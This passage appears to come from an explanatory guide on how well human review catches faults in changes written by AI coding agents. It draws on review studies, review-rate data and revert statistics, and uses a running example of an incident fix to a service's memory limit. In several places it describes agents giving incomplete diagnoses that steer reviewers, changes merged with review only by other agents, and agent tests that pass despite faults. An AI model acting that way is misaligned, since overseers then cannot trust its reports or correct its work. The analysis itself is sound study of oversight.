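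Run names don't prevent duplicates when AWS starts a durable function automatically from a queue or stream of messages. This route doesn't support names, so every retry starts a new run. AWS suggests having the queue start a small ordinary function, which then starts the durable one under a chosen name.

AWS may repeat a step that stopped partway, so the search and the check have to be in the same step as the request that opens the pull request. If the search is a separate step and the function crashes just after GitHub creates the pull request, AWS will reuse the saved search result, "nothing found", and the program will open a duplicate.

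## Do people find the faults when they review AI-written code?

When a program opens a single pull request for an incident, how well human review protects production depends on how often the engineer on call can tell a faulty fix from a good one. Researchers test this ability by planting faults in code and counting how many people catch. In the experiment closest to checking an agent's work, participants missed most of the faults that the automated tests didn't reveal, and they usually felt confident that nothing was wrong.

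### Detection rate and false rejections

A reviewer can fail by approving a faulty change or by rejecting a good one. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer stops, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect score. A team therefore also needs the false-rejection rate, *f*, which is the share of good changes that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose agents propose 100 changes, of which 30 are faulty. Reviewers stop 60% of the faulty changes, which is 18, and wrongly reject 10% of the 70 good ones, which is 7. They merge the remaining 12 faulty changes and 63 good ones, so 16% of the 75 merged changes are faulty. Without review, all 100 would be merged and 30% would be faulty.

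If *p* is the share of proposals that are faulty, the faulty share of merged changes is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The table applies this to the same 100 changes with different reviewers.

| Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Faulty changes merged | Good changes merged | Faulty share of merged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 30 | 70 | 30% |
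| 60% | 10% | 12 | 63 | 16% |
| 40% | 10% | 18 | 63 | 22% |
| 60% | 30% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 15 | 35 | 30% |

A reviewer who rejects half of all changes at random, as in the last row, stops 15 faults, but the merged changes are on average as faulty as they would be without review. Review lowers the proportion of faulty changes among those merged only when *d* is higher than *f*.

Rejecting a good fix also prolongs the outage. If the outage costs $1,000 a minute and lasts half an hour longer, the mistake costs $30,000. On average, seven such mistakes in 100 reviews cost $2,100 per review, nearly a quarter of the $9,000 that a review saves if a faulty fix would cost $50,000.

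The example assumes that a person reads every change, which is far from certain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of reviewed agent pull requests in popular projects had been reviewed only by other agents.

Code reviewers mostly raise issues about how easy the code will be to understand and change later, rather than faults in what it does. Mäntylä and Lassenius found that 77% of the issues reviewers raised were of the first kind and 23% were of the second, as cited in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Neither figure is a detection rate, because both leave out the faults that reviewers missed. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know where the faults are.

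### Faults that the tests miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate programmers, to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, and the participant had to make it pass automated checks before submitting it.

The agent's function was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent fault, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

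Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault than when they had missed it, so an engineer's confidence in an approval is weak evidence that the change is sound.

Success varied widely between tasks. Participants fixed the fault in 75% of attempts at a billing task but in only 8% of attempts at the hardest task. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

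Many participants checked the code without running a test that could have exposed the fault. Some produced the evidence they needed but misread it. Those who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The longer time presumably includes repairing the fault, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped the others. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), as one would expect if they stopped to read and think.

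A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants found 12 of 24 silent faults in tasks that came directly after one where the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, an engineer who has just caught an agent in an obvious mistake may read its next proposal carefully, but may become less careful again after one good proposal.

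Unlike reviewers of a pull request, the participants had asked for the code themselves and had to repair the fault, not just reject the change. Noticing a problem without fixing it counted as a miss, so the detection rate in ordinary review might be higher. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a false-rejection rate. If it were 10%, their result would be close to the 40% row in the table, where reviewers merge 18 of the 30 faulty changes.

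### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Many reviewers say they are more careful when they know that an agent wrote the code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

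| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change that they could not fully verify in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve such a change and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
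| Would stop reviewing if ownership were unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests of an AI-written change, but less likely to accept them as sufficient. These answers are compatible because an agent's code and test can share the same wrong assumption about the problem, and the test will then pass. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

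For human-written changes, 78% of reviewers said that the author's track record influenced their trust. For AI-written changes, the most common substitute was the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, which 57.5% chose. Reviewers have no such person to consider when an alert starts an incident agent. Someone wrote the agent's standing instructions, perhaps months earlier, but nobody who understands checkout-svc asked for this particular fix.

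Rahman and colleagues always asked about human-written changes first, with the matching question about AI-written changes on the same page, which may have exaggerated the contrast between the answers. More importantly, their survey measured attitudes and didn't require anyone to find a fault, so it can't show whether people who demand more evidence catch more faults. The same limit applies to *Hedwig* (2026), which reports that 13 of 21 mostly experienced users of coding agents worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

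### What reviewers do when a label says "AI"

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues used an eye tracker to test whether reviewers treat code differently when they believe an AI wrote it (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026). They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries. Most were developers, and the group averaged seven years of experience.

Each participant had up to ten minutes to review each of four pull requests. Every pull request added one Python file of about 77 lines, without tests. All of the code was human-written. The researchers took it from pre-October 2021 versions of two open-source projects, shortened the files, and planted untidy code and faults such as a wrong variable or function call.

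In two of the four files, one or two passages had a label that named an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, as the author and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Some participants saw a passage with its label and others saw the same passage without it, so the quality of the code couldn't explain a difference in how they read it.

Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages. The label added about five seconds to the 15 seconds they spent on one six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time spent on a more complex 25-line passage. It made almost no difference for short, simple passages. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes made jumps of the same length with and without the label. The researchers used jump length as a measure of thoroughness because shorter jumps suggest closer, line-by-line reading.

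Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults participants found, so it is unknown whether they found more in the labelled code. Participants were also told that their performance would not be assessed. "Same scrutiny" is therefore based on an indirect measure. The extra time may have helped participants find faults, since the researchers cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. But 14 participants said they had used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have been spent comparing it with the code. A label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect.

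The interviews suggest that expectations influence what reviewers look for. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all code, while 12 said they changed their criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less looked for logical errors. Reviewing an incident fix mainly for style would be a poor strategy, because a tidy patch can be based on the wrong diagnosis.

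*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 385 participants chose whether to accept or reject a proposed revision. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others, and was labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but complexity did, with participants accepting incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The experiment can't rule out a small effect of the label, but it gives no reason to expect that marking a change as AI-written will make reviewers catch many more faults.

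Earlier experiments on telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code had mixed results. In 2020, Huang and colleagues found that students accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label named a machine as the author. In the same year, Bertram and colleagues found that a similar label led reviewers to look less at the code and more at the tests. In 2024, Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code, and those participants put more effort into checking it and did better at repairing it. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a label may lose its effect when nearly every change carries it. That would soon happen in a team whose incident fixes all come from an agent.

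### Automation bias alongside low trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence independently. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how it could spread through a review process. An agent links a pull request to the wrong issue, and the person responsible accepts the link because it looks authoritative. Other agents then use the wrong issue to write a summary and choose reviewers. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it also applies to incident fixes, because the engineer reads a diagnosis the agent wrote, supported by log lines the agent selected.

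Reviewers who distrust AI in general can still accept a particular wrong answer, because they may be careful without knowing where to look. When the explanation is fluent and the tests pass, they have no hint of what to check next and may just read the same lines for longer. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, many participants distrusted AI and spent more time on the labelled code, but their eyes moved over it in the same way. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew that the checks were incomplete but still missed 61% of the silent faults.

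People missed some of those faults because they were hard to find, not because of automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues also had no comparison group looking for the same faults in human-written code. Their result shows that people often miss silent faults in AI-written code, but not that they miss more of them than in a colleague's code. Singh and colleagues' result with labels gives some reason to doubt that people miss more in AI-written code.

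People can also check less once a system has done well. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described checking a system's work at first and then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. Checking less saves effort and makes sense if the system is reliable, but it cancels some of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose the share of faulty fixes falls from 30% to 10%, and reviewers relax, so their detection rate drops from 60% to 20%. Out of 100 proposals, they now merge eight faulty ones instead of 12, a drop of only a third, even though the agent makes two-thirds fewer mistakes.

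### Reviewing under time pressure

Urgency could make reviewers more careful because more is at stake, or less careful because they have less time. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the stakes by giving 37 students six bug fixes for a Java charting library, each labelled high or low priority. The labels varied between participants.

Students spent an average of 449 seconds on fixes labelled high priority and 406 seconds on those labelled low priority. They judged 70% of the high-priority fixes correctly and 63% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated the high-priority fixes as better overall, although the researchers had controlled for quality. 68% of the students said that urgency did not affect their decisions.

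The priority labels didn't recreate the pressure of an outage, though. Participants had ten minutes for every fix, whatever its label, and nobody was losing money while they read. The result suggests that knowing a fix is important doesn't by itself make people careless, but it can't show how well an engineer would review a fix with three minutes at night while customers cannot pay. The exact figures also deserve some caution, because the published text contains stray passages from a different study.

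The evidence that haste does harm is weaker. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, one student said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another participant said that when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking. If a faulty fix costs $50,000 and haste lowered the detection rate from 60% to 40%, a review would save $6,000 instead of $9,000. In an outage costing $1,000 a minute, the review would then have to take less than six minutes to pay for itself, down from nine. A hurried reviewer might manage that, but the saving depends on the detection rate, which nobody has measured in these conditions.

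### Would a reviewer notice the memory leak?

If checkout-svc has a memory leak, the fault in the agent's pull request is silent. The new limit is valid configuration, and ordinary tests would probably pass with or without a leak because they rarely run long enough to use up the memory.

The reviewer has a harder job than Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, who could compare the code with a written list of requirements. No such list gives the right memory limit for checkout-svc. Spending 60% longer on the four changed lines would tell the reviewer nothing more about a leak, because the evidence isn't in the diff.

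The reviewer could make several sensible checks and still not be able to tell the two explanations apart. They might confirm that the log contains exit code 137, that the old limit was 128Mi and that 512Mi is a common setting for a service with a cache, but all of this is true whether or not there is a leak. A useful check must have a different result if there is a leak, as looking at a longer record of memory use would.

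In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents said they would block an AI-written change that they could not fully verify in time, while only 5.5% would approve it and note the doubt. Even so, approving the change and noting the doubt is probably the better choice during this outage, because a higher limit may restore sales at little risk. The engineer can record that a leak is still possible and ask someone to check memory use in the morning.

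This also makes a detection rate harder to interpret. A count of merged faulty changes would include a change that an engineer merged for that reason, even though the engineer had not missed the fault. A team that wants to know how well its reviewers do should record whether they questioned the diagnosis as well as whether they approved the change.

### Aids that researchers have tested

To help the human reviewer, an AI can review the change first and share its comments. Tufano and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues across the programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. They asked each developer to review three programs: one without help, one with a review written by GPT-4, and one with a review that listed every issue planted in that program,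 which they told the developer an AI had written. Not everyone contributed all three reviews.

Developers who were given GPT-4's review reported more minor issues than when they reviewed alone, but no more serious ones. They kept 89% of its comments and mostly looked at the places it mentioned rather than searching the rest of the code. Even a complete list of issues saved them no time, because they still had to understand and check each comment. Neither GPT-4's review nor the complete list made them more confident.

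GPT-4 is now a very old model, and current AI reviewers find far more faults. The best one in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), working alone, caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after a merge. A person who starts from such a review would probably catch more of the serious faults than the developers in 2024 did. But the tendency to look only where the AI has commented may now do more harm, since reviewers have less reason to search further when the comments are usually good. A respondent quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that colleagues would ignore other issues because they assumed "the bot would have written it".

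An incident agent's description may steer attention in the same way. The checkout-svc pull request points the reader to the cache and the memory limit but doesn't mention the previous version or a leak. The engineer could counter this by checking the log and recent deployments for a minute or two before reading the agent's explanation. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for measures like this, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help.

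Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, built a tool with a similar option. Ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar reviewed one pull request with an AI summary at the start and another with an assistant that responded only to questions. The researchers designed the second version partly to keep the AI's hints from narrowing the reviewer's attention. Overall, the developers preferred to get the summary first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the developers found, so the version they preferred may not be the one that helps them find more.

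*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes an experiment in which reviewers reported fewer false problems when a change was split into coherent parts. That should reduce false rejections, which matter during an outage, but it doesn't mean reviewers miss fewer faults. Splitting would do little for checkout-svc, whose diff is already as small as is reasonable.

Feedback may help reviewers, though the evidence is indirect. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got the feedback, so practice may explain some of the increase. Engineers rarely get feedback this quickly. Someone who approves a higher memory limit may never hear that a colleague found a leak two weeks later.

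A team could provide that feedback through drills. It could take past incidents whose cause it now knows, pair some with the right fix and others with a plausible wrong one, and ask engineers to approve or reject each fix under a time limit. The team could then measure how often its engineers catch wrong fixes and how often they reject right ones. It would need a fair number of cases to estimate these rates precisely. If engineers caught 12 of 20 wrong fixes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

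## How AI-written changes are reviewed in real projects, and what gets through

Every participant in a code review experiment reads the change, but in real projects some changes reach the main code without any sign that a second person looked at them. A reviewer can't stop a fault in a change they never open. If people review a share *c* of all changes and stop a share *d* of the faulty ones they review, then review stops *c* × *d* of all faulty changes, assuming faulty changes are as likely to be reviewed as good ones.

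In the earlier example, reviewers with a detection rate of 60% read all 100 proposals and let 12 of the 30 faulty ones through. If they review only 68% of the proposals, a recent figure from one company, about 18 faulty ones get through. If they review 16%, the share with any recorded human involvement in a large sample from public projects, about 27 do. In this example, skipping a third of the reviews lets through as many faulty proposals as lowering the detection rate from 60% to 40%.

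### Reviews in public projects

The 16% comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, which covers 33,596 pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

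The first two rows add up to 84%. (The paper's text says that 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests had a mixed review, but its counts, 4,034 of 12,975, give 31.1%.)

The researchers warn that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment. They counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. If an engineer studied the checkout-svc diff for ten minutes and then approved it without commenting, the pull request would fall into the first row.

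The total also depends heavily on one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about two-thirds of these pull requests. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of those by GitHub's Copilot. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, note that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login. A developer can ask Codex for a change, read it carefully and merge it without creating a review record. The 84% therefore probably overstates how many changes went unread, by an unknown amount.

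In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing style check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. An instruction counts as human involvement even if the person who gave it never judged the code. The researchers counted nearly all other comments as direct review, including ones that said only "lgtm" (looks good to me).

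Measured review rates can be much higher under stricter definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI research and development projects and counts a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author submitted a formal review. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use were reviewed. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so much of it may come from a few people who submit many changes. The review rate fell below 30% for accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests.

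In the same projects, reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, on both human-written and AI-written changes. They may be reading less closely, or changes may now contain more routine code that needs no comment.

Few projects have written AI policies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement.

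### A company that doubled its output

Public projects depend partly on volunteers, so a company's records may be a better guide to teams with an on-call rota. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it was attributing about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

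Each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests, the added ones were larger, and reviewers could not keep up. The share of changes with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

An engineer who has eight hours a week to review 16 changes can spend half an hour on each. With 32 changes, that falls to 15 minutes, even if they are no larger.

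Yet the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. If human review had been stopping many faults, they should have risen. There are several possible reasons why they didn't:

- The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for.
- Engineers may have skipped mainly the low-risk changes, in which case the formula *c* × *d* exaggerates the loss.
- The agents may have improved, since two much stronger models came out during the study.
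- The lost reviews may have been mostly about style and readability, which rarely lead to a revert.

The data from He and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and which one is right matters a great deal to a team considering dropping human review. Even with a flat revert rate, twice as many changes means about twice as many reverts.

The company was unusually favourable to AI coding, with no limits on how much its developers could use the tools, so he and his colleagues treat its productivity gains as an upper bound. The pressure on reviewers may also be close to an upper bound, since it grows with the number of changes.

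### What reviewers say about the load

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Respondents reported how often they had certain experiences as reviewers and how this frequency had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI.

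| Experience | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix for a fault in an email product. It solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail, and the team noticed only after the code was in. This kind of mistake is dangerous in an incident fix because a reviewer who checks only that the original fault is gone will approve it.

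More than half of the respondents (56%) found it harder to keep up with reviews than before, and 22% found it easier. Those who used AI to help with reviews reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, probably because overloaded people are more likely to try it. Most respondents still thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). These are opinions from one company, where about 9% of those invited took part, and the survey can't show whether the reviews actually improved.

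Incident fixes make up a small part of this workload. Their advantage over other changes is that someone is waiting for them, so they are unlikely to sit unread in a queue or be merged unnoticed. The greater risk is that an engineer who has spent the day approving changes after a brief look will approve an incident fix the same way at 3 a.m.

### Longer conversations, but fewer questions

People discuss agents' code at slightly greater length than code written by other people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects between 2022 and November 2025, each attached to particular lines of code. Conversations had 1.76 comments on average when a person reviewed another person's code, and 11.8% more when a person reviewed an agent's code, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. The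 average for agents' code comes from only 6,519 of the conversations.

The extra comments do not necessarily mean closer scrutiny. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The reviewer spent much of the exchange finding out what the agent could do.

Reviewers also asked agents less often to explain the context or purpose of a change. Such requests made up 31% of opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agents' code. Reviewers may expect little from an agent's answer, or agents may get simpler tasks that need less explanation. These are the most useful questions to ask about an incident fix. "Why 512Mi?" or "Did the previous version crash too?" could have exposed the gaps in the checkout-svc diagnosis, whereas a comment on a line of the diff probably would not have.

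### Changes to deployment settings

Incident fixes often change both a service's code and how it runs. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied merged pull requests that changed both the application and the files that control how a project builds, tests or deploys it. They took pull requests from June and July 2025 from two collections, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. They called a merge silent if nobody except the author had commented on or reviewed the change.

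| Author and collection | Pull requests | Silent merges |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 19.0% |

In AIDev, half of the agents' silent merges happened within about 26 minutes of the pull request opening, and in MOSAIC-3M, half happened within 31 minutes. When someone stepped in, the median time to merge was 50 hours in AIDev and 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

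Evidence is inconsistent on whether agents' pull requests get a formal review more often when they affect deployment. In AIDev, 53.1% of those that did were formally reviewed, compared with 47.5% of similar pull requests that changed only application code. In MOSAIC-3M, the share was lower for deployment changes (36.2% compared with 52.5%), but this difference comes from only 80 matched pairs and could be due to chance. People's changes got a review in just over 70% of cases, with or without deployment files.

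An obvious explanation for the silent merges is that maintainers use agents for their own work and see no need for a second opinion. To test this, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors, who cannot merge anything themselves. Human-written ones got a review in 82.7% of cases, agents' in 63.6%. After allowing for the size of the change and the popularity of the project, the odds of a review were 63.7% lower for agents. (Odds compare reviewed with unreviewed changes, so this is the same gap of about 19 points on another scale.)

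The test is not conclusive, because an agent with its own GitHub account may count as an outsider even when a maintainer started it and read the result. But if these contributors really were outsiders, someone inside the project merged more than a third of the agents' changes without a recorded review, and a rule that a person must do the merging would not have affected those changes.

These changes only partly resemble incident fixes. About three-quarters of them touched CI files, while fewer than one in five touched container settings. The checkout-svc fix would not have qualified, because it edits a configuration file and no application code. The large share of CI changes is also a concern. When a pull request changes both the code and the pipeline that tests it, passing the tests proves less, so a person has more reason to read the changes.

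### How often teams revert agents' changes

Kraishan followed merged pull requests from five agents for 90 days and compared them with human-written ones from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025. Later changes reverted (undid) 11.5% of the human-written pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ clearly from the human rate, and the Claude Code figure is based on only 267 pull requests.

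These rates depend on a rough method. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file with the most changes and searched its later history for a commit whose message mentioned a revert. If a team undid a different change to the same file, the original pull request still counted as reverted. Files that many people edit are more likely to produce such false matches. The method probably overcounts, because it seems unlikely that teams undid one in nine of the changes that people make.

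The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human-written pull requests come from 810 projects and the agents' come from 2,807. The other 1,997 projects have no human revert rate to compare with, and if they revert changes less often, Codex would look better than it is.

A more basic problem is that teams choose which tasks to give an agent. Someone may ask Codex for a small, well-defined change and give a risky redesign to a colleague. Codex's revert rate could be low, and Devin's high, because Codex got easier tasks. Kraishan points out that nobody assigned the tasks at random, so the rates cannot show which agent writes the best code, or whether agents write better code than people.

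Revert counts also miss faults that nobody noticed, and engineers often fix the bugs they do notice with another change instead of a revert. Some reverts have nothing to do with faults, for example when a team decides to delay a feature.

### Follow-up fixes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later corrections to merged agent pull requests. They started with 6,774 pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and searched for a later fix to at least one of the same files within 30 days. Of the 4,505 pull requests with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had such a fix.

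The researchers used an AI model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether each matched later change actually corrected the earlier one. By this test, only 4.5% of the pull requests had a later fix, about a fifth of the share found by matching files alone. This is another reason to doubt Kraishan's absolute revert rates, which came from matching by file and message without such a check.

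To compare agents with people fairly, the researchers used pull requests from the same period, ending in June 2025. Of the agents' merged changes, 3.68% needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. The true ratio could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.4, because the estimate is based on only 74 agent changes and 95 human ones that needed a fix.

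The agents rank quite differently on fixes than on reverts.

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Fixed within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest rate of fixes. Its users may prefer to correct a faulty change rather than undo it, or the projects that use it may differ. A team choosing an agent by revert rate might choose differently if it went by the rate of fixes. All of these agents are well over a year old.

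Half of the fixes came within the first week, and the same agent wrote 69.6% of them. This saves people from writing those fixes, but someone still has to review a second change to code whose problems were missed in the first review.

### Whether review made a difference

Across all projects, the agents' changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received fewer comments than those that didn't. Within a single project, the pattern for comments reversed. A change with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

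More discussion is unlikely to have caused the faults. Difficult changes attract more comments and revisions, and they are also more likely to contain faults. To separate the effect of review from the effect of difficulty, researchers would have to compare equally difficult changes with and without review, ideally assigning review at random.

A later fix also doesn't show whether anyone read the original change. A reviewer may have studied it and missed the fault, or merged it unread. If reviewers are missing faults, the team needs better evidence in the pull request or more time for review, but if nobody is reading the changes, it needs to enforce the reviews it already has.

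### Bugs traced to earlier changes

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found a more favourable result for agents. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human-written ones, all from Python projects with at least 100 stars, using data up to November 2025. They searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash", then used a standard algorithm to find the commit that had last changed the corrected lines. They counted that commit as the origin of the bug.

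By this measure, agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than people's at every stage of the projects' use of agents. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and even there it was negligible in size.

This seems to contradict the 1.62 from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. The keyword search may be part of the reason. A message such as "fix typo" starts a search for a bug that never existed, and such false matches affect both agents and people, which makes a real difference between them harder to detect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues removed most of their false matches, so their comparison is probably more informative, but it has far fewer cases. The projects, languages and periods also differ. Together, the two results support only the conclusion that agents' merged changes in 2025 caused about as many later bugs as people's, or moderately more.

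### New problems in merged bug fixes

None of these samples consists only of bug fixes, the closest ordinary equivalent to an incident fix. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 agent-written bug fixes merged through pull requests in 206 Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a tool that checks code for likely problems without running it, on each project before and after the fix.

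The fix introduced at least one new problem in 190 cases (15.7%). Of the 1,190 new problems, 89% were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Another 83 were pieces of security-sensitive code that a person should check.

The remaining 48 were bugs, and SonarQube gave 41 of them its highest severity rating. The most common, with 23 cases, was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments. In Python, this usually crashes the program when it reaches that line. A test that ran the line would have exposed the bug, so presumably the projects had no such test, or someone merged the fix without running the test.

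Cynthia and colleagues had no human-written fixes to compare with, so 15.7% may be better or worse than what people achieve. Their severity ratings come from SonarQube rather than from observed failures. Like the automatic checks on a pull request, SonarQube cannot determine whether a fix resolved the original bug.

### How a missed memory leak would appear

Suppose checkout-svc does have a memory leak, the engineer merges the higher limit, and a colleague finds and fixes the leak two weeks later. The agent's diagnosis was wrong, and the review did not correct it. Most methods used in these studies would still count the change as sound.

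| Method | Would it count the change as faulty? |
|---|---|
| Search for reverts within 90 days | Only if a later commit to the same file mentions a revert |
| Search for fixes within 30 days | Only if the repair also edits the configuration file |
| Tracing corrected lines | Probably not, because the trace leads to the code that introduced the leak |
| SonarQube | No, because 512Mi is a valid setting |

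The same would be true of many wrong diagnoses, where the agent makes its change in the wrong place and the eventual repair has no visible link to the first attempt. The low rates of follow-up fixes in public projects are therefore weak evidence of how often an incident agent misdiagnoses a failure.

A team has better information about its own incidents because it knows what each fix was meant to achieve. It can mark a fix as failed if the same fault returns or if a later investigation finds a different cause. If engineers also note what they checked when they approve a fix, the team can tell whether the reviewer of a failed fix checked the wrong thing or didn't check at all.

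## When software approves the change

If engineers approve fixes without reading them, a team can try to enforce careful review, or it can let software approve some changes and have engineers review the rest. Several companies chose the second option in 2026. This may be reasonable, because AI reviewers now find many of the bugs that people miss. Whether it suits an incident fix depends on which bugs the software misses and how much harm the change could do.

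### The case against a compulsory human merge

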